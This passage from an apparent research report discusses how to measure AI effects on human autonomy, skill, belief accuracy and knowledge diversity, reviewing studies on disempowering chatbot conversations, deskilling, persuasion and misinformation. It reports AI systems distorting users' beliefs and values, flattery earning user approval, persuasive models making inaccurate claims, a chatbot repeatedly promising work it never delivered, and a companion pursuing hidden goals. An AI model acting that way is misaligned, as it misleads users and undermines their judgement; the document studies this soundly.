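Such users are, in an obvious sense, in charge of the conversation. The Human Agency Scale, which Shao and others proposed in 2025, offers a way to rate transcripts on this, from AI acting alone to complete human control. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) reports applying it to about 250,000 conversations. The human led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18%. These figures may reassure someone who worries about people handing over their work. But a user who directs a long conversation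 about an imaginary plot could rate high for human agency and still rate severe for reality distortion, which concerns how the conversation may affect the user's beliefs and values rather than who leads it.

### Why approval and self-report can mislead

Asking users whether they are satisfied would take less work than rating transcripts. Sharma and colleagues tested how well this might work using more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval fell well below average only when there were signs of actual value or action distortion, and those signs often included regret.

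Users who leave ratings are not typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less agreeable answer. The researchers acknowledge that these users may also sincerely want to defer to the assistant. Even so, an assessor who used approval as a measurement endpoint for authenticity could record an improvement while the risk grew.

This matters because many developers train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues used one to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies. Selecting the highest-scoring answers barely changed the rate of such replies. The result is less alarming than the thumbs data, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary preference training to fix the problem.

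Longer interviews have a related weakness. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Participants most commonly felt that AI had strengthened their ability to shape their lives. One business owner believed it had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%. She kept using her chatbot even though it had repeatedly promised her a presentation for investors and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to produce it. Another participant welcomed the help with data analysis but had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum, for fear of "getting dumb".

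Beacock and colleagues warn that feeling more capable may not mean being more capable, especially in the long run. The people who perceived the largest gains had unpredictable lives and little support, and they used chatbots with the fewest limits. In the Claude data, signs of vulnerability were associated with higher rates of disempowerment potential. Self-reports and transcript ratings may therefore give opposite results for the people most at risk. An assessor would need both measures from the same people to find out which was right.

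Measuring authenticity still requires self-report, because only the person can say what they value. But the questions should cover the particular decision and the values behind it, which a general question about feeling empowered does not.

### Testing the assistant

Researchers can avoid using private transcripts by testing how assistants behave. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future willfully by acting in their environment. They chose six assistant behaviours that might support agency and tested each with 500 simulated queries.

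| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money or another ordinary benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
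| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate queries for each behaviour and rated their quality. The researchers sorted the best 2,000 into 500 groups of similar queries and took one from each. Another model, o3, scored the assistants' answers by starting at ten points and deducting for faults. Under "encourage learning", for example, an answer loses seven points for giving away the solution and four for asking no guiding questions. When a simulated statistics student asked for help working out why a measure of fit kept falling, Claude 3 Haiku explained the reason outright and scored zero, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment for the student to try and scored ten.

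Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation. Newer models did not reliably support agency better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for maintaining social boundaries, but Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how assistants behave in late 2026.

Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people score 900 of the answers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from chance. The o3 model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The researchers see this as support for using o3 as a judge. But the results also show that people agree little on which answers support agency, so matching their average score doesn't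 establish which answers do.

Some of the disagreement is about the behaviours themselves. An experienced user may prefer a quick answer based on reasonable assumptions to a clarifying question. A lonely user who wants a companion may see a refusal as a limit on their choices. The test of value manipulation uses strange values, such as a love of palindromes, because ordinary political or religious ones would raise other moral issues and might trigger safety filters. An assistant that respects these strange values may still put pressure on someone's religious beliefs.

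Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating HumanAgencyBench as an objective measure of agency, a leaderboard or a score to maximise. In ecological terms, a score describes the stressor, here the assistant's behaviour, because the users are simulated and each test consists of a single query and answer. An LC50, by contrast, is calculated from deaths among real fish. To use the score as a measurement endpoint for human agency, an assessor would need evidence that people who use higher-scoring assistants keep more control over their lives. The researchers recommend randomised trials to look for such effects.

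### Measuring skill after AI

Competence is easier to measure, because researchers can take the AI away and see how people perform. The best-known example, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), covers four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared later colonoscopies done without AI with those from the three months before it was introduced.

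Their measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21% of the original rate. Bengio and colleagues write that clinicians' ability to detect tumours dropped "by 6%", which readers could easily take as a relative fall. A relative fall of 6% would have left the rate at 26.7%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives both the absolute and the relative fall. Its search found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

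The study cannot establish that AI caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences between patients may remain. Much of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose combined rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The combined rate of the 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which may partly be regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

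A larger study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% afterwards. Neither before-and-after difference was statistically significant.

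The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could disappear once the AI is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without losing their skill. The Norwegian measure would also miss a decline in finding very small growths. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. An endpoint for unaided performance should therefore state whether the doctors are still using AI at other times.

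Neither study randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI over a long period. The randomised experiments provide stronger evidence about cause but are much shorter. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants a series of fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that already held the answers, and the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. However, the exclusion rules may have left weaker participants in the AI group.

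A second experiment corrected this and found a smaller gap: AI users solved 71% of the final problems, and people without AI solved 77%. The difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant. Most of the harm seemed to be among the 61% of AI users who mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain this.

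Liu and colleagues cite stronger evidence on this point from an experiment by Bastani and others. Help from GPT-4 during maths practice worsened high school students' later unaided work, but a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. This gives some support for scoring "encourage learning" in HumanAgencyBench, though it doesn't validate the other five behaviours.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have asked more often. The study is more useful as a warning about measurement. People did better with AI than they later did alone, so an employer's records of AI-assisted work would be a bad substitute for testing competence without AI.

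The studies using fraction problems and puzzles mostly show what happens when people miss practice, while the Polish study concerns doctors who already had the skill. Trainees and experts should therefore be separate entities. Trainees who use AI won't necessarily do worse. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later did better on quality measures, although the study included only six doctors.

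### Is a lost skill a loss of autonomy?

Proof that people had lost a skill would not show that they had lost autonomy. Sharma and colleagues argue that deskilling "is not necessarily disempowering". In their view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to perceive the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act on their values. Their definition concerns what actually happens to people, regardless of what they could do without help.

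Bengio and colleagues give competence a larger role because they think both authenticity and agency depend on it. They warn that people who hand cognitive tasks to AI may engage less with the reasoning and become less able to act autonomously. On this view, a person who can no longer weigh evidence has lost some autonomy, even if an assistant gives them excellent advice.

The disagreement shrinks once someone names a particular skill. GPS is a convincing example because it is reliable and a navigator can often check it against a visible coastline. Finding an adenoma is different because a doctor who misses one may never find out. It is also a matter of accurate perception, so it could meet the exception that Sharma and colleagues allow. Still, the patient suffers most from the mistake, and the harm is to their health. The colonoscopy results are therefore much better evidence about professional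 competence than about anyone's autonomy.

Another view is that human skill matters little if AI produces better results. One expert summed up this view as "who cares if more cancer is identified" in a comment published by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science. The opposing argument was that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it properly.

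The Polish paper gives only limited support to the same expert's reading that AI still spots more cancers overall. Its main measure was the share of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma or cancer, and most of the findings were adenomas. That share was 25.3% with AI, compared with 22.4% for doctors working without it in the same period and 28.4% before AI was introduced. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance, but the figures don't show that patients gained anything to offset the lost skill.

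With the outcome-based definition, assessors may detect a lost ability too late. While an assistant gives good advice, nobody can tell whether its users would notice bad advice. The loss becomes visible only when the assistant makes a mistake, changes or becomes unavailable, and by then the ability may be hard to restore. But counting every lost ability would be too broad, since it would include trivial ones such as remembering telephone numbers. A reasonable compromise is to include skills that people need to check the AI's work or manage without it, and to explain why each one is included.

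### Two illustrative endpoints

For an endpoint on competence, the entity could be the experienced doctors in a national health service who use AI when performing colonoscopies. The attribute would be their adenoma detection rate on randomly chosen days without AI.

This endpoint meets most of Suter's criteria. The public cares about cancer, and the definition is unambiguous. An assessor could replace biological relevance with a hospital's ability to keep working when its software fails. The endpoint is practical to measure because hospitals already record what doctors find. The evidence for susceptibility is the weakest, since the Polish and Norwegian results differ. EPA's approach would still allow the endpoint, because an assessor can choose something plausibly at risk before anyone has proved the harm.

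Its main limitation is that doctors may have a skill without using it when AI is present. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. A hospital that wanted to know whether doctors could supervise the AI would also need to measure how often they catch its mistakes.

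An endpoint for authenticity is harder to write. The entity could be adults who consult an assistant about ending a close relationship, and the attribute could be how well their decision agrees with their own values. The assessor would record each person's values and inclination before the conversation. Six months later, the person would reread the conversation and judge whether the decision had been their own.

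The later judgement would mean more if people knew how the assistant had influenced them. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a way to tell them. After 22 adults had chatted for a month with an AI companion called Day, the researchers revealed the goal Day had pursued in each conversation. An assessor could similarly point out where an assistant had favoured one option or left out an alternative, then ask whether the person still stood by the decision.

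Social relevance is easy to defend here, and the effects extend to partners and children. There is also reason to think people are susceptible. Relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of disempowerment potential in the Claude data, and Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot that helped people write shifted their opinions towards its suggestions. But that experiment was not about relationships, and nobody could use it to predict how many people would make a decision that conflicts with their values.

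The operational definition is weaker than the one for colonoscopy. People may reject a decision because it turned out badly, even though it was entirely their own at the time. Others may defend a decision because the assistant changed their values. People's values may also change for good reasons during a difficult six months. It would help to compare them with people randomly assigned to an assistant that asks questions without giving a verdict, because hindsight and ordinary changes of mind should affect both groups. The comparison could show whether one kind of assistant leaves more people with decisions they no longer recognise as their own, but it would not identify which individuals had lost authenticity.

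## Turning epistemic health into endpoints

A person can stand by every decision they made with an AI assistant's help and still be wrong about the facts behind it. Sharma and colleagues treated such mistakes as disempowerment when they rated conversations with Claude for distorted beliefs. Epistemic health covers much more than what one person believes after one conversation. Like "ecosystem health", a phrase ecologists have argued over, the term doesn't specify what an assessor should measure.

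### Four values in one phrase

People who worry about epistemic health may want people to hold accurate beliefs, to be able to tell true claims from false ones, or to trust a source only as far as its reliability justifies. They may also want a society to keep a wide range of claims accessible. Each of these values leads to a different endpoint, and this table gives examples.

| Value | Entity | Attribute |
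|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | Adults who discuss an election with an assistant | Share of factual statements about the parties' policies that they judge correctly |
| Discernment | Adults who read AI summaries of the news | Ability to tell true headlines from false ones |
| Trust that tracks reliability | Pharmacists who ask an assistant about drug interactions | How much more often they accept its correct answers than its wrong ones |
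| Range of claims | The adult population of a country | Number of distinct claims about a public issue that its members know |

A person or a society can have one of these without the others. Patients with a good assistant may hold accurate beliefs about their illness without being able to spot a false one, which was one objection to the health ministry's questionnaire. Someone who disbelieves everything they read won't fall for hoaxes, but will also ignore a true warning that the tap water is unsafe. And a country could learn the same ten facts about nuclear power and forget the rest of what is known about it.

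Accuracy, discernment and trust are attributes of individuals, but the range of claims is an attribute of a population, so averaging individual scores won't reveal it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes the effects of a person's direct dealings with AI from the effects on society, which arise as those dealings add up and as AI changes the sources that everyone uses.

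### Telling true from false

Researchers test discernment by asking people how reliable headlines seem and counting the mistakes, but many studies have used only false headlines. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) argue that a low rating for false headlines could come from good judgement or from distrust of all news. True news is also far more common than false news on social media, so training that made people slightly more suspicious of everything could do more harm than good. They re-analysed seven studies and found that some interventions, including training, reduced belief in true content as much as in false content.

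Signal detection theory can separate good judgement from general distrust. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) explains it with a scale of how true each headline seems to a reader. True headlines tend to sit higher on the scale than false ones, but the two groups overlap. The reader sets a cut-off and accepts every headline above it. The hit rate is the share of true headlines the reader accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false headlines accepted.

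Sensitivity, also called discrimination, measures how far apart the two groups are in the reader's mind. Response bias is the reader's general tendency to answer "true" or "false". Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, give the usual formulas, in which d′ is sensitivity and c is response bias:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

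The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50% and 1 for about 84%. A positive c means that the reader leans towards "false".

Suppose a reader accepts 84% of true headlines and 50% of false ones. The z values are 1 and 0, so sensitivity is 1 and c is −0.5. After a training course, the same reader accepts 69% of true headlines and 31% of false ones. The z values are then 0.5 and −0.5, so sensitivity is still 1, but c has risen to 0. The course's designers could report the 19-point fall in belief in false headlines as a success. But belief in true headlines has also fallen, by 15 points, and the reader is no better at telling the two apart.

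Guay and colleagues recommend subtracting the average rating of false content from the average rating of true content, but these numbers also show a weakness in that remedy. If the assessor uses acceptance rates, the difference grows from 34 points to 38, although the reader has only become stricter. Their approach does have the advantage of making a value judgement explicit. A simple subtraction treats rejecting a truth and accepting a falsehood as equally bad, and they ask researchers to state that assumption, or a different weighting, before collecting data.

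### Scepticism or skill?

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used signal detection to re-analyse five published studies of two online games, Bad News and Go Viral!. In Bad News, the player plays someone who spreads fake news and has to gain followers without losing credibility. Over about 15 minutes, the player practises six techniques, such as impersonating people and inventing conspiracy theories. The designers hoped a weak dose of misinformation would work like a vaccine. Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that it did, because players rated fake news as less reliable afterwards.

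Participants in these studies had rated headlines on a seven-point scale. The re-analysis treated each point on the scale as a possible cut-off and plotted the hit rates against the false alarm rates. The area under the curve is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who never confuses true with false. In one of the experiments, the average area for 96 people who played Bad News went from 0.73 to 0.75, a change that could be due to chance. Their response bias, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.07 to 0.24, so they had become more sceptical of all the headlines.

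The pooled results were similar. Compared with control groups that played Tetris or nothing, people who played the games became more sceptical, with a standardised effect of 0.41. The effect on discrimination was 0.08, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The largest study, with 13,564 players, did find slightly better discrimination. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think this is because its true headlines were obviously true, while its false ones, which the study's researchers had made up, were more ambiguous, so players could change their minds only about the false ones.

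Some of the extra scepticism may come from the tests. In most of the studies, false headlines greatly outnumbered true ones, so participants could have learned that "false" was usually the right answer. But such learning would not easily explain why players shifted more towards scepticism than control groups that rated the same headlines.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical overall. But a preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, pooled individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, and its results support the critics.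 Inoculation and media literacy training made people more sceptical overall but did not improve their discrimination. Paying people improved their discrimination without making them more sceptical, which suggests that some mistakes come from lack of effort.

The choice of headlines may explain part of the disagreement. In a study of 1,002 people in India, Bad News appeared to improve discrimination substantially, with an effect of 0.45. But everyone rated the same set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set may simply have been easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and varied which set came first. They found no significant change in discrimination or bias, though their sample was too small to rule out a small benefit. Both sides have a stake in the result.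 Simchon's co-author Sander van der Linden co-wrote the first evaluation of Bad News, and two of the three researchers on the Indian retest wrote the original critique.

Whichever side of this dispute is right, an endpoint such as "belief in false news" would have counted the games as a success. The attribute should therefore be discrimination, with response bias reported beside it. Response bias matters in its own right because people may already err mostly by doubting the truth. Pfänder and Altay combined 303 results from 67 papers. In 298 of them, people rated true news as more accurate than false news, but in 203 they made more errors on true news than on false. If people do err mostly by doubting the truth, knowing that AI can fake almost anything could harm them more, by adding to that doubt, than believing the fakes does.

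Warnings about AI also need to be tested for whether they improve people's judgement, because a warning could protect people's opinions by making them resist sound arguments as firmly as misleading ones. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants read a general warning before a conversation with an AI that tried to change their views. The researchers measured participants' views and their general trust in AI before and after.

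### Trust that tracks reliability

Surveys often ask people how much they trust AI, but assessors can learn little about epistemic health from the answers unless they also know how reliable the AI is, since strong trust in an excellent assistant is as appropriate as weak trust in a poor one. Assessors therefore need to record how people respond to correct and wrong answers. They can use signal detection for this too, counting an accepted correct answer as a hit and an accepted wrong answer as a false alarm. A pharmacist who accepts 95% of an assistant's correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones may trust it because it is usually right, but barely distinguishes its correct answers from its wrong ones.

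*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments with assistants that ran on GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. When participants received feedback, their trust came to reflect the assistant's reliability, both among university students and among older adults recruited online. This is encouraging, but everyday users often get no feedback. Someone who asks about a historical date or a drug's side effects may never find out that the answer was wrong. The experiments were also short compared with months or years of use, and participants earned nothing extra for being accurate.

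Trust can become less discriminating while beliefs become more accurate. For example, suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, and its user accepts all its correct answers and catches and corrects half of its mistakes. The user ends up with the right answer 90% of the time. If the user then switches to an assistant that is right 98% of the time and stops checking, the user's accuracy rises to 98%, but they no longer catch any mistakes. This change would count as an improvement on an endpoint for accurate beliefs but as a complete loss on one for discriminating trust.

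This loss, like the loss of the skills people need to check an AI's work, matters most if the assistant later makes a serious mistake. An assessor who reported only one of the two endpoints would be deciding for everyone whether to accept that risk.

Marchal and colleagues focus on the AI, and want developers to show that it is competent and that others can test its claims. An assessor could use this evidence to judge how much trust the AI deserves, but not how much people actually trust it, because users may rely too much or too little even on a competent assistant.

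### When an AI changes people's minds

Researchers have stronger evidence that AI can change beliefs than that it makes beliefs less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated, from 0 to 100, their agreement with statements about one of 707 political issues. Most then discussed the issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards, participants rated the statements again, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

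The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points more than the control condition, compared with 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. Conversation had more effect than reading a 200-word persuasive message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Among participants from the first experiment who were contacted a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Giving the models personal information so they could tailor their arguments to each person added less than half a point on average, though many people fear this kind of persuasion. Instructing the models to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points with a basic instruction to 10.6. With this instruction, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Training models specifically for persuasion also made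 them more persuasive, especially open models. It raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9.

Hackenburg and colleagues then used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is worrying because people seem to respond to the amount of apparent evidence, and a nine-minute conversation leaves little time to check 25 claims.

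Even so, an assessor could not measure harm by the change in opinion. Many of the opinions were about what the government should do, and such opinions are not simply true or false. A person may also move ten points for good reasons.

*Just the Facts* (2026) shows persuasion working in the other direction, with an AI arguing against conspiracy theories that participants believed. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, only 5.7% of those who had leaned towards belief ended up leaning against it, compared with 16.5% in the standard version. Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and their belief still fell by an average of 9.1 points. Facts therefore seem to drive persuasion in both cases, but here the change presumably made beliefs more accurate.

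An endpoint on accurate beliefs should instead use statements that fact-checkers can verify. In the election example from the table, the assessor could ask people about the parties' published policies before they use an assistant and again a month later. The delay matters because more than half of the change in opinion in the British experiment had faded after a month. The assessor should include both true and false statements, since a persuasive assistant could also talk people out of true beliefs.

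The British experiment also resembles a toxicity test in that participants received a fixed dose, a conversation with a model instructed to persuade them. Their responses show how susceptible people are, but not how often they meet such a model in ordinary life. The models are also out of date. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than experts when people were randomly matched with an AI or a human persuader without being told which. An assessor who combined the 2025 effect sizes with data on current use could therefore underestimate the risk.

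### Counting claims as ecologists count species

An AI that said only true things could still damage epistemic health if it told everyone the same few things. Andrew Peterson called this danger knowledge collapse and defined it as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people (quoted in Peter, Simperl and Devlin, *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). The worry is that people will come to rely on AI for what they know, and that less common claims will disappear from its answers even though they survive in books and archives.

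Testing this requires a measure of how varied a set of claims is. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, borrowed one from ecology, where it is used to describe the variety of species in a habitat. They asked each AI model about a topic in 200 different ways, for example by requesting an essay on it. A language model then split the answers into individual claims, and software grouped claims that meant the same thing. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" would count as one claim made twice. Each group corresponds to a species, and each occurrence of the claim to an individual animal.

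The simplest measure would be the number of different claims, but this ignores how often each one appears. Wright and colleagues used Hill-Shannon diversity, which takes the frequencies into account:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in the sample that belong to group i, and the sum runs over all groups. If a model makes four claims equally often, each share is 0.25. The sum, with its minus sign, is ln 4, or about 1.39, and D is exactly 4. If one claim makes up 0.7 of the total and the other three 0.1 each, the sum is about 0.94 and D is about 2.6. The model still makes four different claims, but its answers are only as varied as 2.6 equally common claims would be.

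The sum inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is called entropy, and researchers often report it alone. Taking the exponential makes comparisons easier to interpret. A model that makes eight claims equally often has a D of 8, twice that of a model that makes four claims equally often, but its entropy is only 1.5 times as high.

Sample size causes a further difficulty, which ecologists also face. A few hours of netting may turn up nearly every species in a small pond but only a fraction of those in a tropical lake, so equal effort would make the lake look less diverse than it is. Similarly, a sample of 1,000 claims might include almost every claim a repetitive model can produce on a topic but miss many of the rare claims a more varied model can produce.

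Wright and colleagues therefore compared samples that were equally complete, even if they differed in size. They estimated each sample's coverage, which is roughly the chance that the model's next claim would belong to a group already in the sample. The estimate depends mainly on how many groups appear only once, since many such groups suggest that others remain unseen. Suppose that two samples contain 1,000 claims each. The first has 100 groups that appear once and 50 that appear twice, so its estimated coverage is about 90%. The second has 400 that appear once and 100 that appear twice, so its estimated coverage is about 60%. To compare them, the researchers would discard claims at random from the first sample until its coverage also fell to about 60%.

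They applied this method to 155 topics and 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, and collected 70 million claims. Diversity rose over time in three of the four model families, but not in Qwen. The largest gains from one generation to the next came with two of the newest models, GPT-5 and Gemma 3. This counts against the simplest version of the knowledge collapse story, in which each new model is less diverse than the last.

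Yet every system was less diverse than a baseline made from the top 40 Google results for each topic. The baseline averaged 3,110, and the highest-scoring model, GPT-5, scored 2,621. The true gap is probably wider, because the web pages had lower coverage than the models' answers and the researchers could not fully correct for this.

Models that could draw on web pages gave more varied answers than the same models without them. The gains differed between countries and were larger, for example, for topics about the United States, where the search results were more varied. These gains could shrink as AI writes more of the web. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI already writes about 9% of US news articles, in whole or in part.

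### Do diverse outputs mean diverse beliefs?

Wright and colleagues measured what models write, not what people come to believe. A user typically asks about a topic such as the Berlin Wall once or twice, not in 200 ways, and sees a small part of what the model could have said. The population may still learn a wide range of claims if different users see different parts, but if most people phrase the question in much the same way, they may all learn the same few claims, even from a model that scored well.

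The search baseline has a similar problem. Few people read 40 web pages on a topic. Someone who used to read only the first page could learn more from an AI answer that draws on several, even though the web as a whole is more varied than the AI. To show a loss, an assessor would have to compare what people learn from AI with what they actually learned from search.

Like a HumanAgencyBench score, the diversity of a model's output describes the stressor. An assessor could apply the same formula much closer to the endpoint by asking a random sample of adults to write down what they know about a public issue, such as the causes of a housing shortage. Software would group their claims, and the assessor would calculate D for the whole sample. Comparing two surveys taken a few years apart would again require equal coverage. The result would still understate the range of claims within people's reach,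 since they can look up what they don't remember. The assessor could therefore give some respondents half an hour with their usual sources and count the additional claims they find.

### Is more diversity better?

Hill-Shannon diversity doesn't measure whether claims are true. A model that makes four true claims equally often scores 4, and it would score 8 if it added four false claims and made all eight equally often. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity has to be considered together with factuality and relevance. The problem affects their surprising finding that small models gave more varied answers than large ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models repeat themselves more because they memorise more. But small models may also make more mistakes, and new false claims could raise their diversity scores.

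A partial solution is to count only claims that an independent source supports. For a different purpose, Wright and colleagues took topics connected with eight countries, kept only the claims that also appeared in English or local-language Wikipedia, and recalculated diversity. The models' answers reflected the English pages significantly more than the local ones in five countries, and the local pages significantly more in none. This filter would remove many claims the models invented, but also true claims that Wikipedia's editors have overlooked, which may be the ones at risk of disappearing.

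Peter and colleagues point out that narrower output isn't bad in itself, because developers train models to be more accurate and less toxic, and both aims rule out some answers. They argue that researchers should find out which topics gain or lose prominence. They asked models for solutions to climate change, sorted the answers into 48 topics, and compared each model with the version that existed before its developer trained it to answer users. This comparison shows what that training removed, whereas a search baseline shows how the finished product compares with the web. Identifying the topics matters because diversity could fall by the same amount whether a model stops recommending a discredited remedy, which benefits users, or stops mentioning flood defences, which could be a serious loss.

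There can also be too much diversity even when accuracy is the aim. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of training text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models. They then repeatedly retrained the models on text the whole group had produced, and tested how well each predicted genuine Wikipedia text. A single model did best at first because it had trained on all the data, but it deteriorated quickly when it learned from its own output. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Over ten rounds, the group of four had the best average performance.

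The best number of models rose with the number of rounds, so the right amount of diversity depended on the time horizon. These models were tiny by current standards, and predicting text is not the same as knowing the truth, but the experiment still gives reason not to treat diversity as something to maximise. An assessor who adopts diversity as an attribute should specify which claims count and report their accuracy separately, so that nobody mistakes a surge in made-up claims for a recovery.

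## Turning human influence over institutions into endpoints

A country's people could hold accurate and varied beliefs about a housing shortage and still have no effect on what their government does about it. An assessor with endpoints only for autonomy and epistemic health would miss this problem, because those endpoints describe people and the fault would lie in how an institution responds to them.

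### Losing influence without a harmful act

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Companies, governments and individuals would hand work to AI because it was cheaper or better, and the loss would build up from those choices.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because of deliberate pressure, such as votes, strikes and boycotts, but more because institutions need people. Shops sell coffee to people who have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the damage it can do to them.

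AI could remove institutions' need for people. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to a faster rival. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives largely on oil revenue or similar income and so depends less on its public. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible, but every oil state so far has still needed human police, so the argument goes well beyond experience.

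Attempts to fix one institution may weaken people's influence over another. If the state pays everyone an income from AI profits, people can still buy coffee, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them. Sharma and colleagues connect this to their own work on conversations, suggesting that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work that doesn't reflect human values.

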